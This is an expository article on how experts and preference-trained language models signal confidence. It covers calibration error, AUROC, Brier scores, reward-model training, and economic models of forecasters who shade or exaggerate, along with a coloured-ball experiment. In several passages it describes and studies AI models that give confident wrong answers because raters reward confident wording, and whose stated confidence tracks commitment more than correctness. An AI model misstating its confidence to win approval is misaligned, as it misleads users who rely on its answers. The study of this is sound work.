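# Confidence signaling by experts and overconfident answers from preference-trained AI

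## What confidence and calibration mean for experts and language models

Confidence signaling is the way a speaker conveys how sure they are of a claim, through a number, wording, or the boldness of the claim itself. Listeners need the signal most when they cannot check the claim, and in those cases an expert who wants to look well informed has a reason to misstate their confidence. Economists have modeled such experts for decades. A similar problem may affect language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them partly on people's judgments of which answer is better.

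A rater, a person who compares a model's answers for training, might see two answers to the question "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" One is "The capital is Luganville," and the other is "I'm not sure, but it may be Luganville." Both are wrong (the capital is Port Vila), and the rater has to pick one. The hedged answer is arguably better, since a user who reads it is more likely to look the city up. But a rater who doesn't know the capital may find the unhedged answer clearer and more competent. If enough raters choose that way, training will make unhedged wrong answers more common.

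Readers treat a plain answer as confident even though it contains no phrase such as "I'm certain". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals along with the opening words of an AI agent's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. The participants didn't see the answer itself, so they had to judge by the wording alone. After a strengthener such as "I'm certain it's", they relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time. After a plain opening they did so nearly as often, and after a hedge about 90% of them chose to look the answer up.

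If raters reward confident wording, a language model in training is in a position similar to the expert's. Some economists' models predict that experts in that position will exaggerate and others that they will be too cautious, depending on what the audience can check and what experts know about their own ability. Do raters, and the software that developers train to imitate them, reward confident wording? And how much of the calibration loss measured after such training does that reward explain, given that other parts of training could also cause it?

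### Calibration and its limits

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities agree with frequencies: of the claims they give 70%, about 70% turn out true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite set of answers can test this at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups:

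calibration error = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here m indexes the groups, nₘ is the number of answers in group m, n is the total number of answers, accuracyₘ is the group's share of right answers, and confidenceₘ is its average confidence. The result is the expected calibration error, often abbreviated ECE.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90% to five of its answers, and four of those are right. It gives 60% to the other five, and two of those are right. Accuracy is 80% in the 90% group, a gap of 0.10, and 40% in the 60% group, a gap of 0.20. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Both gaps here are overconfidence, but the formula takes absolute values, and a model that understated its chances by the same amounts would also get 0.15. (Ten answers are far too few in practice. One more right answer in the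 90% group would turn its overconfidence into underconfidence of the same size.)

If the model instead gives 60% to all ten answers, its calibration error falls to zero because six of the ten are right, but the user can no longer tell which answers to trust. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same constant 0.6 to make this point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. In a footnote to *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day. That forecaster passes the calibration test, which is why they call calibration only a "minimal statistical requirement".

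The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model that answered with 90% and 60% confidence scores 17/24, about 0.71, and the constant forecast scores 0.5.

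An AUROC of 0.71 is realistic but not very good. Yona and colleagues report that published values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

### A score that makes honesty the best policy

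A forecaster whose pay depends on calibration error alone can do well by throwing information away. A better yardstick came out of weather forecasting, where people had argued for over half a century about how to grade forecasts by the time of Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The score that now carries Brier's name penalises the squared distance between the stated probability q and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't:

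Brier score = −(q − o)²

With the minus sign, a higher score is better and zero is the best possible. Some authors drop the minus sign, so a lower score is better.

Let p be the probability that the forecaster actually believes. The score they should expect from reporting q is then

p · [−(q − 1)²] + (1 − p) · [−q²]
= −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain q, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The other term reaches its maximum, zero, only when q = p. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of −0.21; reporting 95% lowers that to about −0.27. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the probability one believes gives the highest expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper when no other report does equally well, as is true of the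 Brier score.

The table adds a third way to report confidence in the ten answers, with 80% for the better group and 40% for the worse one, matching each group's accuracy.

| Confidence given to the same ten answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.71 | −0.225 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | −0.240 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.71 | −0.200 |

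The overconfident but informative report has a better Brier score than the calibrated but uninformative one, and the report that is both calibrated and informative has the best score of the three.

Forecasting tournaments use rules of this kind. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. But Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that these rules no longer guarantee honesty once the forecaster also gains something else that varies with the report, such as permission to act without supervision.

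### Extreme estimates and confident ones

Suppose the public expects the economy to grow by 3%. One forecaster predicts 6%, and another says, "I am sure it is 3%." The first forecast is extreme, meaning far from the public expectation, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. The second forecaster claims near certainty about a forecast that matches the public expectation.

The model of forecasting in Marinovic and colleagues makes the separation exact. Everyone shares a public expectation μ with precision ν (precision is one over the variance, so a higher value means less uncertainty). Each forecaster also sees a private signal s with precision τ. The honest forecast, the forecaster's actual best estimate, is the weighted average

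honest forecast = (ν · μ + τ · s) / (ν + τ).

If the public expectation is 3%, a forecaster's private signal is 9%, and the two are equally precise, the honest forecast is 6%. Reporting 7% would be exaggeration, because it is further from the public expectation than the honest forecast, and reporting 4% would be shading, because it is closer. The forecaster's remaining uncertainty has variance 1/(ν + τ), which does not depend on the signal s. A colleague with an equally precise signal of 3% would honestly forecast 3% and be equally sure.

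An extreme forecast can still be an indirect sign of good information. Better-informed experts have more precise signals, which deserve more weight, so their honest forecasts lie further from the public expectation on average. Listeners who know this may admire bold forecasts, and forecasters who expect that admiration may be tempted to exaggerate. On yes-or-no questions, extremity and confidence are nearly the same. If the public expectation is 50%, a forecast of 95% is both extreme and confident. Hedges and strengtheners change the expressed certainty without changing the estimate.

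### Three places to read a model's confidence

We can judge a human forecaster's confidence only by what they say, but we can assess a language model's confidence in three ways. The first is the answer probability, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer when generating it. We can calculate this because the model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The second is the stated confidence the model gives when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "highly likely". The third is the wording of the answer, which may contain hedges or strengtheners.

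A model's answer probability, stated confidence and wording can disagree. A model might produce "Luganville" in four attempts out of ten, an answer probability of around 40%, but state 90% confidence when a user asks how sure it is. It might also write "The capital is Luganville" with no marker of confidence or doubt, and readers in the experiment with the obscure capitals mostly relied on answers worded that way.

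In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared several such readings on the assistants of that time. They estimated answer probability by sampling ten answers per question. They also asked for confidence as a number and as a phrase from a fixed list, and converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. For GPT-4, the ranking of the readings depended on the questions. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the phrase had the lowest calibration error, at 0.148, against 0.201 for the number and 0.219 for answer probability. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the number had the lowest error, at 0.024, against 0.051 for the phrase and 0.078 for answer probability.

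A model's measured calibration can also depend on the prompt used to compute its answer probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and varied only the text before the answer, across 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. After the bare question, the answer probability averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 combinations. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers thus looked underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt. In 8 combinations, changing the prompt also changed whether answer probability or stated confidence had the lower calibration error. Showing that training damaged a model's calibration therefore requires using the same type of prompt for the measurements before and after training.

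Stated confidence has a different weakness, in that it may not estimate correctness at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to submit the answer to a user or withdraw it. In 7 of 8 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence on a labelled scale predicted that decision clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The same was true of answer probability in only 2 of 8. This pattern could arise even if stated confidence carried only information about correctness, provided that models withdrew answers below some level of confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shares with answer probability. The remainder still predicted the decision but did little better than chance at predicting correctness.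 In an extreme case, one model gave a confidence of 100 in over 98% of its numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro, a hard test on which the tested models' accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 0.49.

A model that states an overconfident number may still have better information internally. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a reasoning model, one that writes out a chain of thought before it answers, that gave a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer to a factual question. Yet a simple linear formula fitted to the network's internal activity produced calibrated confidence on questions of that kind.

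Wording is the measure of a model's confidence that most users see, and it is the hardest to score because someone has to turn phrases into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of mapping "I am not very sure" to 0.3. People disagree about such mappings. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that 30% and 70% are both reasonable for "I believe the answer is apple". A cruder check avoids the mapping and counts how often answers with each kind of wording are right. Zhou and colleagues did this for nine models from 2023 on four-way multiple-choice questions and found that 53% of answers with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", were right, against 32% of those with a hedge. The wording carried some information, but answers with a strengthener were still wrong nearly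 half the time.

Other research compares a model's wording with its own uncertainty instead of with whether its answers are correct. Yona and colleagues call this agreement "faithful uncertainty", meaning that a model should say "I am confident" only when it would probably give the same answer if asked again. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a scale on which wording unrelated to the model's uncertainty scores 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. A model could score 1 and still often be wrong, as long as it gave the same wrong answers each time.

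### How preference training works

Developers start from a base model, which has learned to predict text, and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference training then adjusts the model according to judgments of which of two answers is better. In the common form that Lovén and colleagues summarise, the model first produces two answers, A and B, to the same prompt x, and a rater picks one.

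To turn many such choices into scores, developers assume a model of choice due to Bradley and Terry. Each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and

P(rater picks A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))],

where exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the better answer 73%.

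Nobody observes these scores directly, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to produce them. They adjust it until the raters' recorded choices are as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −average of log P(rater picks the chosen answer over the rejected one).

The reward model can then score answers that no rater has ever seen. The developers use it to train the language model itself, by maximising

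average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀).

In this formula, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and the average runs over prompts x and the answers y that π generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that π gives answer y to prompt x. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this difference. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward strange text that happens to score well. A variant called direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

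The preference-training formulas do not include the correct answer. The Brier score does include the outcome o, which is why honest forecasts score best in expectation. In preference training, correctness affects the reward only through the raters' choices, so if raters like a certain tone, the model is rewarded for using it whether or not the claim is right.

The size of the effect depends on β. For any fixed reward model, the objective is highest when π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose, for illustration, that raters pick the plain Luganville answer over the hedged one 60% of the time and that the reward model learns this exactly. Suppose also that the starting model writes only these two answers, equally often. The plain answer then scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With β = 1, the model that maximizes the objective writes the plain answer 60% of the time,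 the same as the raters' preference. With β = 0.2 it does so 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 98%.

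## Why wanting to look accurate can make forecasters cautious

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that wanting to look well informed can lead a forecaster away from the honest forecast, even though that forecast is the most likely to land near the truth. If the audience takes forecasts at face value, the forecaster does better by shading the forecast toward the public expectation. The paper uses a model of reputational cheap talk, in which the expert can report anything without a direct penalty and cares only about looking well informed.

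The model has the same ingredients as the honest forecast in the previous section. The public expects an outcome x to be near μ, with precision ν, and the forecaster sees a private signal s that scatters around x with precision τ. The new ingredient is talent. More talented forecasters get signals closer to the outcome on average, but nobody knows how talented this forecaster is, not even the forecaster. (The precision τ already allows for that uncertainty.)

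The forecaster sees the signal and announces a forecast. Once the outcome is public, the audience uses both the forecast and the outcome to revise its opinion of the forecaster's talent. The forecaster wants that opinion to be as high as possible and has no stake in what anyone does with the forecast.

### The incentive to shade

To find the honest forecast, multiply the probability density of x before the signal by the density of the signal given x. Up to a constant, the product is

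exp{ −½ · [ν(x − μ)² + τ(s − x)²] }.

Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution, with precision ν + τ and its centre at

h(s) = (ν · μ + τ · s) / (ν + τ),

which is the honest forecast. Take μ = 0 and ν = τ = 1, and suppose the signal is 2. The honest forecast is then 1.

An audience that expects honesty can infer from a forecast of 1 that the forecaster's signal was 2. When the outcome arrives, the audience compares it with the signal rather than the forecast, because it judges talent by how close the signal was. If the outcome is 1, the audience marks the forecaster down for a signal that missed by 1, even though the forecast was exactly right. The forecaster gets the best possible reputation when the outcome is 2, because the signal was then exactly right, although the forecast missed by 1.

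After seeing a signal of 2, the forecaster expects an outcome around 1 and so wants the audience to infer a signal of 1. An honest forecaster with a signal of 1 would report 0.5, so our forecaster reports 0.5 too. This reduces the expected squared distance between the inferred signal and the outcome from 1.5 to 0.5, which makes the forecaster look better informed. But it also raises the expected squared error of the forecast itself from 0.5 to 0.75.

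The same steps work for any values. The forecaster wants the audience to infer the signal h(s), and an honest forecaster with that signal would report h(h(s)), so

best deviation = h(h(s)) = μ + (τ / (τ + ν))² · (s − μ).

An honest forecaster puts weight τ/(τ + ν) on the signal, where τ is the signal's precision and ν is the precision of the public information. A forecaster who deviates to look more accurate uses the square of that weight. If the two precisions are equal, the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.25, which is the largest drop possible. If the signal is nine times as precise as the public information, the weight drops only from 0.9 to 0.81.

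The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the normal curve. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) prove in a companion paper, *Reputational cheap talk*, that the forecaster leans toward the public expectation whenever the prior is symmetric with a single peak and signals scatter symmetrically around the outcome, with smaller errors more likely and more typical of talented forecasters. *The strategy of professional forecasting* shows that the incentive persists even when the audience judges a track record of several forecasts together, and also when it sees the outcome only with some noise.

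In this model, cautious forecasters prefer conventional answers, though they can still state them very firmly. This caution depends on forecasters not knowing how talented they are. Experts who know they are good may instead have an incentive to exaggerate.

### What gets through when the audience catches on

The deviation works only if the audience doesn't expect it. An audience that knows how forecasters shade their forecasts will read 0.5 as a signal of 2. To pass for someone with a signal of 1, the forecaster would then have to report 0.25, and once the audience had adjusted to that, 0.125. The incentive to shade remains after each adjustment, because whenever the audience can infer the signal s from the forecast, the forecaster would prefer that it infer h(s).

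Economists call a situation an equilibrium if the audience is right about how the forecaster reports and the forecaster cannot gain by reporting differently. The argument above rules out any equilibrium in which the audience learns the exact signal. There is always a useless equilibrium in which the forecaster says the same thing whatever the signal and the audience ignores the report.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also find an informative equilibrium with two messages. The forecaster says "high" if the signal is above μ and "low" if it is below. After a signal above μ, the forecaster thinks the outcome will probably also be above μ, and if it is, "high" makes a better impression than "low". The forecaster therefore has no reason to lie about the direction. In the example, a signal of 2 gives a 92% chance that the outcome is above zero. A signal of 0.1 gives only a 53% chance, but that still makes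 "high" the better choice.

The dividing line has to be at μ. Suppose the audience thought "high" meant a signal above 1. A forecaster with a signal of 1.1 has an honest forecast of 0.55, so they expect the outcome to fall below 1. They would rather say "low", so the audience's belief would be wrong.

What number should a listener attach to "high"? The natural choice is the average honest forecast among forecasters who would say it. For a normal distribution, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π) standard deviations, so the two messages amount to forecasts of

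μ ± √( 2τ / (πν(ν + τ)) ).

In the example, this is ±√(1/π), or about ±0.56. A forecaster with a signal of 2 and one with a signal of 0.1 both effectively forecast 0.56, although their honest forecasts are 1 and 0.05. The errors in the two directions balance out, so these forecasts are imprecise but not biased toward μ on average.

The loss of precision is considerable. Someone who hears no forecast and guesses zero has an expected squared error of 1. An honest forecast would cut that to 0.5, but the two-message forecast cuts it only to about 0.68. For any values of ν and τ, the listener gets 2/π, or about 64%, of the improvement that honesty would have brought. (The proof shows that no other equilibrium uses exactly two messages. It doesn't exclude equilibria with more.)

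In the model, forecasters shade their forecasts toward the public expectation when listeners are naive and give vague forecasts when listeners are fully rational. I expect real audiences to fall in between, and Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that the pull toward the public expectation should matter in practice when the audience is not fully rational. This pull can also produce a lasting bias when forecasters care about accuracy as well as reputation.

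### When honesty survives

Forecasters have an incentive to shade their forecasts when they combine a private signal with public information, and the incentive disappears when only one of the two matters. With no public information (ν close to zero), the honest forecast is the signal itself, so the weight on the signal is 1 and squaring it changes nothing. The incentive also disappears with a perfect signal (τ growing without limit), because the forecaster then knows the outcome and has no reason to move away from it.

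The second argument does not require a perfect signal. *Reputational cheap talk* describes an expert whose signal is either exactly right or pure noise, on a question with a continuous range of possible answers. A witness who either remembers a number plate or has made one up is in roughly this position. The remembered number may well be wrong, but any other is almost certain to be, so the witness does best to report the remembered one. The paper proves that, outside special cases like these, full honesty is impossible for nearly every prior and nearly every way of valuing reputation, provided that signals vary continuously.

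Forecasters also stay honest if the audience commits in advance to judging them by the size of the error, |forecast − outcome|. A forecast of 1 followed by an outcome of 1 then gets full marks, and the forecaster can do no better than to report the honest forecast. The Brier score is one such rule for probabilities. But the audience must stick to the rule even though it could learn more about the forecaster's talent by inferring the signal from the forecast. An audience that mistook the forecast for the raw signal would unintentionally have the same effect, because it would compare the forecast itself with the outcome.

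Honest reporting is easier to sustain on yes-or-no questions, because a forecaster with only two possible signals must report either the true one or its opposite and cannot shade the report slightly. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that truthful reporting is an equilibrium if the public expectation is no more lopsided than the signal is reliable. If signals are right 75% of the time, an expert can report honestly when the public puts the chance of "yes" anywhere between 25% and 75%. At 80%, an expert who gets a "no" signal still thinks "yes" is more likely and will say "yes". Because the expert would say "yes" after either signal, the answer gives the public no information.

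### Advisers who copy each other

The idea that concern for reputation leads people to conform is older than this model. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each has a good or a bad signal about whether the investment will pay off. Smart managers' signals carry information and dumb managers' signals are noise, but the managers don't know which type they are. Employers see both decisions and later the result.

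Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would copy each other only if smart managers tended to make the same mistakes. If smart managers tend to see the same signals, a second manager who contradicts the first makes both look more likely to be dumb. A second manager who copies the first and turns out wrong can share the blame, since two smart managers might well have been misled by the same signal.

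In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that shared mistakes are mostly unnecessary for herding. Scharfstein and Stein had also assumed that smart and dumb managers are equally likely to get a good signal. When good and bad signals are equally reliable, that holds only if the investment's initial chance of success is 50%. Suppose the first manager invests, which reveals a good signal, and the second has a bad one. The two signals cancel and the chance of success returns to 50%, so without shared mistakes the second manager would have no preference between copying and dissenting. Shared mistakes make the second manager prefer to copy.

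Suppose instead that the chance of success starts at 60%, and that each manager's signal is right 70% of the time, independently of the other's. After the first manager invests, the chance of success rises to 78%. A bad signal brings the second manager's estimate back to 60%. Because the signals are independent, the second manager can't excuse a failure as a mistake both signals shared. But success is still more likely than failure, so investing is more likely to look right afterwards, and the second manager invests despite the bad signal.

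The second manager copies the first because the public expectation leans one way and managers don't know whether to trust themselves. In the terms of the forecasting model, the first manager's decision becomes part of the public information, and the second manager leans toward it as a lone forecaster leans toward μ. Shared mistakes strengthen this tendency. In some other settings copying depends on them, for instance when managers know enough about their own ability that they would otherwise be willing to dissent.

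Copying the first manager can be sensible, because their decision is evidence. But suppose success earns 1 and failure costs 2. At a 60% chance of success, the investment loses 0.2 on average, so an owner who had seen both signals would turn it down. The second manager invests anyway, because their reputation depends on being right and not on the size of the loss.

### A laboratory test with coloured balls

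Testing these models on real forecasters is hard because researchers rarely know what a forecaster privately believed. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, published in *Management Science* in 2023, by creating the private information themselves. Their 94 participants played either a reporter or an evaluator for 64 rounds, with new pairs each round.

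The experiment used balls with a coloured core inside a coloured shell. The core stood for the outcome and the shell for the reporter's signal. Each ball came from one of two urns with equal probability. In the informative urn, every shell matched its core. In the uninformative urn, half of the shells were blue and half orange, regardless of the core's colour. The reporter learned only the shell's colour and reported "blue" or "orange". The evaluator then saw the report and the core, and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was more accurate.

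Blue cores made up 6 out of 10 in some rounds and 8 out of 10 in others. Reporters chose a plan before each draw. They had to report a blue shell as blue, so they could lie only by calling an orange shell blue.

Shells matched their cores 75% of the time overall, so the theory for yes-or-no questions applies directly. When 6 in 10 cores are blue, an orange shell means a 67% chance that the core is orange, and truthful reporting can be an equilibrium, though lying can be too. When 8 in 10 are blue, the chance is only 43%, and the only equilibrium is to report "blue" every time.

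Meloso and colleagues point out that without the check against the core, a reporter facing a trusting evaluator would always want to say "blue", because blue shells are more common in the informative urn. A rater who cannot look up the right answer is in a similar position to that evaluator, and may reward whatever answer seemed likely beforehand.

Experienced reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time when 6 in 10 cores were blue and 37% when 8 in 10 were. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction. But they often lied even where telling the truth could have been an equilibrium and had a very slightly higher payoff given how evaluators actually behaved.

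The evaluators' estimates fit the theory less well. The table compares their average estimates with what someone who knew how often reporters lied would estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

| Report and core | 6 in 10 blue: actual | 6 in 10 blue: Bayes' rule | 8 in 10 blue: actual | 8 in 10 blue: Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", core blue | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
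| "Blue", core orange | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| "Orange", core orange | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |
| "Orange", core blue | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

In an earlier working paper on the experiment, Meloso and colleagues highlighted two behaviours that standard theory does not predict. The first is that many reporters told the truth even when lying would have raised their expected score. With 8 blue cores in 10, a reporter who saw an orange shell could expect a score about 10 percentage points higher by lying, yet more than a third of plans were truthful. About 30% of reporters were mostly truthful in both conditions, 41% mostly lied in both, and only 15% switched as the theory predicts. A dislike of lying is one plausible reason for the unexpected truthfulness.

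Evaluators also overreacted to accuracy. When more reporters say "blue" regardless of what they saw, a wrong "blue" is weaker evidence about the quality of the signal, so evaluators should punish it less. Instead they punished it more, with an average estimate of 30% where Bayes' rule gives 44%. Meloso and colleagues found that this fits evaluators who treat an accurate report as a sign of honesty and an inaccurate one as a sign of lying.

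This mistake reduced the gain from lying. If evaluators had followed Bayes' rule, the gain from calling an orange shell blue would have been about 22 points instead of 10. Roughly half of the difference comes from evaluators' harsh estimates after a wrong "blue". The rest comes from their overly lenient estimates after a wrong "orange", which should get zero because only the uninformative urn can produce it.

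Some reporters may have lied because they doubted that evaluators would trust them. To test this, the researchers had 47 other people report to a computer that applied Bayes' rule and assumed every report was truthful. With 6 blue cores in 10, the share of truthful plans rose by 17 percentage points, to about 66%. With 8 in 10 it hardly changed, as the theory predicts, because lying to a trusting evaluator benefits the reporter in that case. Another 48 people reported to a computer that started with no strong assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience. They behaved much like the people who reported to humans.

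## When experts exaggerate to look able

Forecasters who don't know how talented they are, and whose audience waits for the outcome, have a reason to tone down their forecasts. Experts may exaggerate instead if they know their own ability and the audience judges them before the outcome is known. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) study a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to appear to learn fast. The market sees the decisions but not how good the project is. The manager exaggerates their own information early on, but later becomes too reluctant to change their investments when new information arrives.

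### Why an extreme opinion looks able

Well-informed people's honest forecasts vary more, so an audience can take an extreme forecast as a sign of ability even before it can check the outcome. The forecasting model from the previous sections shows how strong this sign is. Let the public expectation be 0 with precision 1. Half of the forecasters are weak, with signals of precision 1, and half are strong, with signals of precision 3. Each forecaster knows their own type, but the audience doesn't.

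A weak forecaster's signal has variance 1/1 + 1/1 = 2 around the public expectation, and a strong forecaster's has variance 1/1 + 1/3 = 4/3. The weak forecaster's signals are more scattered, but the weak forecaster also trusts them less. Honest forecasts put a weight of 1/2 on a weak signal and 3/4 on a strong one, so their variances are

weak: (1/2)² · 2 = 0.5
strong: (3/4)² · 4/3 = 0.75.

By Bayes' rule, an audience that sees an honest forecast f and nothing else should set the odds that the forecaster is strong at

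√(0.5/0.75) · exp(f²/3) ≈ 0.82 · exp(f²/3).

A forecast of 0, which matches the public expectation, lowers the chance that the forecaster is strong from 50% to about 45%. A forecast of 1 raises it to 53%, a forecast of 2 to 76% and a forecast of 3 to 94%. Any forecast more than 0.78 from the public expectation improves the forecaster's reputation. But 27% of weak forecasters' honest forecasts are that far out, compared with 37% of strong forecasters', so only very bold forecasts are strong evidence of ability.

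Suppose a weak forecaster gets a signal of 2. If they honestly forecast 1, the audience will think there is a 53% chance that they are strong. A strong forecaster with the same signal would honestly forecast 1.5, which would raise that estimate to 63%. The weak forecaster can also say 1.5, and in this example they could even say 3, because the audience judges them before the outcome is known.

Forecasts would become meaningless if nothing discouraged exaggeration. A manager, for example, usually has some stake in how the investment turns out. Suppose a forecaster's payoff is 0.72 times the logarithm of the audience's odds that the forecaster is strong, minus the squared error of the forecast. If the audience takes forecasts at face value, forecasters of both types do best to report about 1.32 times their honest forecast.

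An audience that expects exaggeration will scale the forecasts back down, which reduces the gain from exaggerating further. In this example, the process settles when everyone reports 1.2 times their honest forecast and the audience divides by 1.2. The audience then learns every honest forecast exactly, and nobody looks more able than if everyone had been honest. But a forecaster who stops exaggerating will be underrated. Someone whose honest forecast is 2 has to report 2.4 to get the 76% they would get if everyone were honest. If they report 2, the audience reads it as 1.67 and gives them 67%.

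### What happens if only one assumption changes

Being judged early makes experts bold only if they know how far to trust their own information, because only then does boldness make them look able. Forecasters who don't know whether they are strong or weak can't adjust how much they trust their signals. Any two with the same signal therefore make the same honest forecast, and an audience can work out the signal from the forecast. Since weak forecasters' signals are more scattered, an extreme signal suggests that the forecaster is weak. A signal of 2 lowers the chance that the forecaster is strong to 43%, while a signal of 0 raises it to 55%.

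Ottaviani and Sørensen also discuss a model by Brandenburger and Polak in which stock market investors assess an investment before its outcome is known. Managers in this model want investors to think well of the investment itself, and they too have an incentive to be conservative.

Self-knowledge can produce exaggeration even when the audience waits for the outcome. Consider an audience that takes forecasts as honest and then sees the outcome x. A forecast of 2 gives the forecaster an 81% chance of being strong if the outcome is 2, but only 7% if the outcome is 0. For any forecast f, the logarithm of the odds is

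constant + 2·f·x − (2/3)·f² − x².

A forecaster who wants to maximize the average value of this expression can replace x in the second term with their honest forecast h, the outcome they expect. The result, 2·f·h − (2/3)·f², is highest at f = 1.5h, so the forecaster exaggerates by half. A weak forecaster with a signal of 2 reports 1.5 instead of 1, which is what a strong forecaster with the same signal would honestly report. Checking forecasts against the outcome limits the exaggeration, because a more extreme forecast would risk too large a miss, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

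Ottaviani and Sørensen likewise expect forecasters who know their ability well enough to exaggerate, even when audiences can check accuracy.

### Why boldness turns into stubbornness

In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers exaggerate new information at first and later resist it. They resist it because a large change of course suggests that their earlier decision rested on poor information. A manager who was well informed at the start should have little left to learn.

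To see this in numbers, suppose that each forecaster in the example gets a second signal about the same outcome, as precise as their first. Honest forecasts after both signals have variance 2/3 for weak forecasters and 6/7 for strong ones. An honest revision is unrelated to the forecast it replaces, so its variance is the difference between the variances after and before:

| | Weak forecaster | Strong forecaster |
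|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first forecast | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the revision after a second signal | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Strong forecasters tend to make more extreme first forecasts and smaller revisions afterwards. Suppose a first forecast of 2 implies a 76% chance that the forecaster is strong. Revising it by 1 lowers that chance to 42%, while leaving it unchanged raises it to 79%. A forecaster whose new signal calls for a large revision therefore has an incentive to report a smaller one.

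The timing of the reversal depends on how precise the signals are compared with public information. If the signals had precisions of 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 3, strong forecasters would still have a lot to learn after one signal, and they would make larger revisions than weak forecasters until the seventh signal. The reversal might not happen if strong forecasters' information improved fast enough. If their second signal had a precision of 12, for example, they would again make the larger revisions, so changing their minds would make them look able.

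The prediction is about repeated decisions on one question whose answer stays unknown, so it doesn't imply that experts become more cautious on new questions as they get older. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999) suggests the opposite. As Ottaviani and Sørensen read it, young managers should be conservative because they know little about their own ability, while older managers should exaggerate because they have learned more about it.

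### Contradicting public opinion

An expert making a yes-or-no decision cannot exaggerate by degrees, but they can look independent by going against what everyone else believes. Avery and Chevalier show that managers with no private knowledge of their ability follow the herd, while those with enough of it "anti-herd", contradicting others more often than their information justifies.

Suppose other managers' investments have raised a project's apparent chance of success to 70%. A strong manager's signal is right 90% of the time, and a weak manager's is right 55% of the time. After a bad signal, the strong manager puts the chance of success at 21% and rejects the project. After the same signal, the weak manager still puts it at 66% and, if honest, invests.

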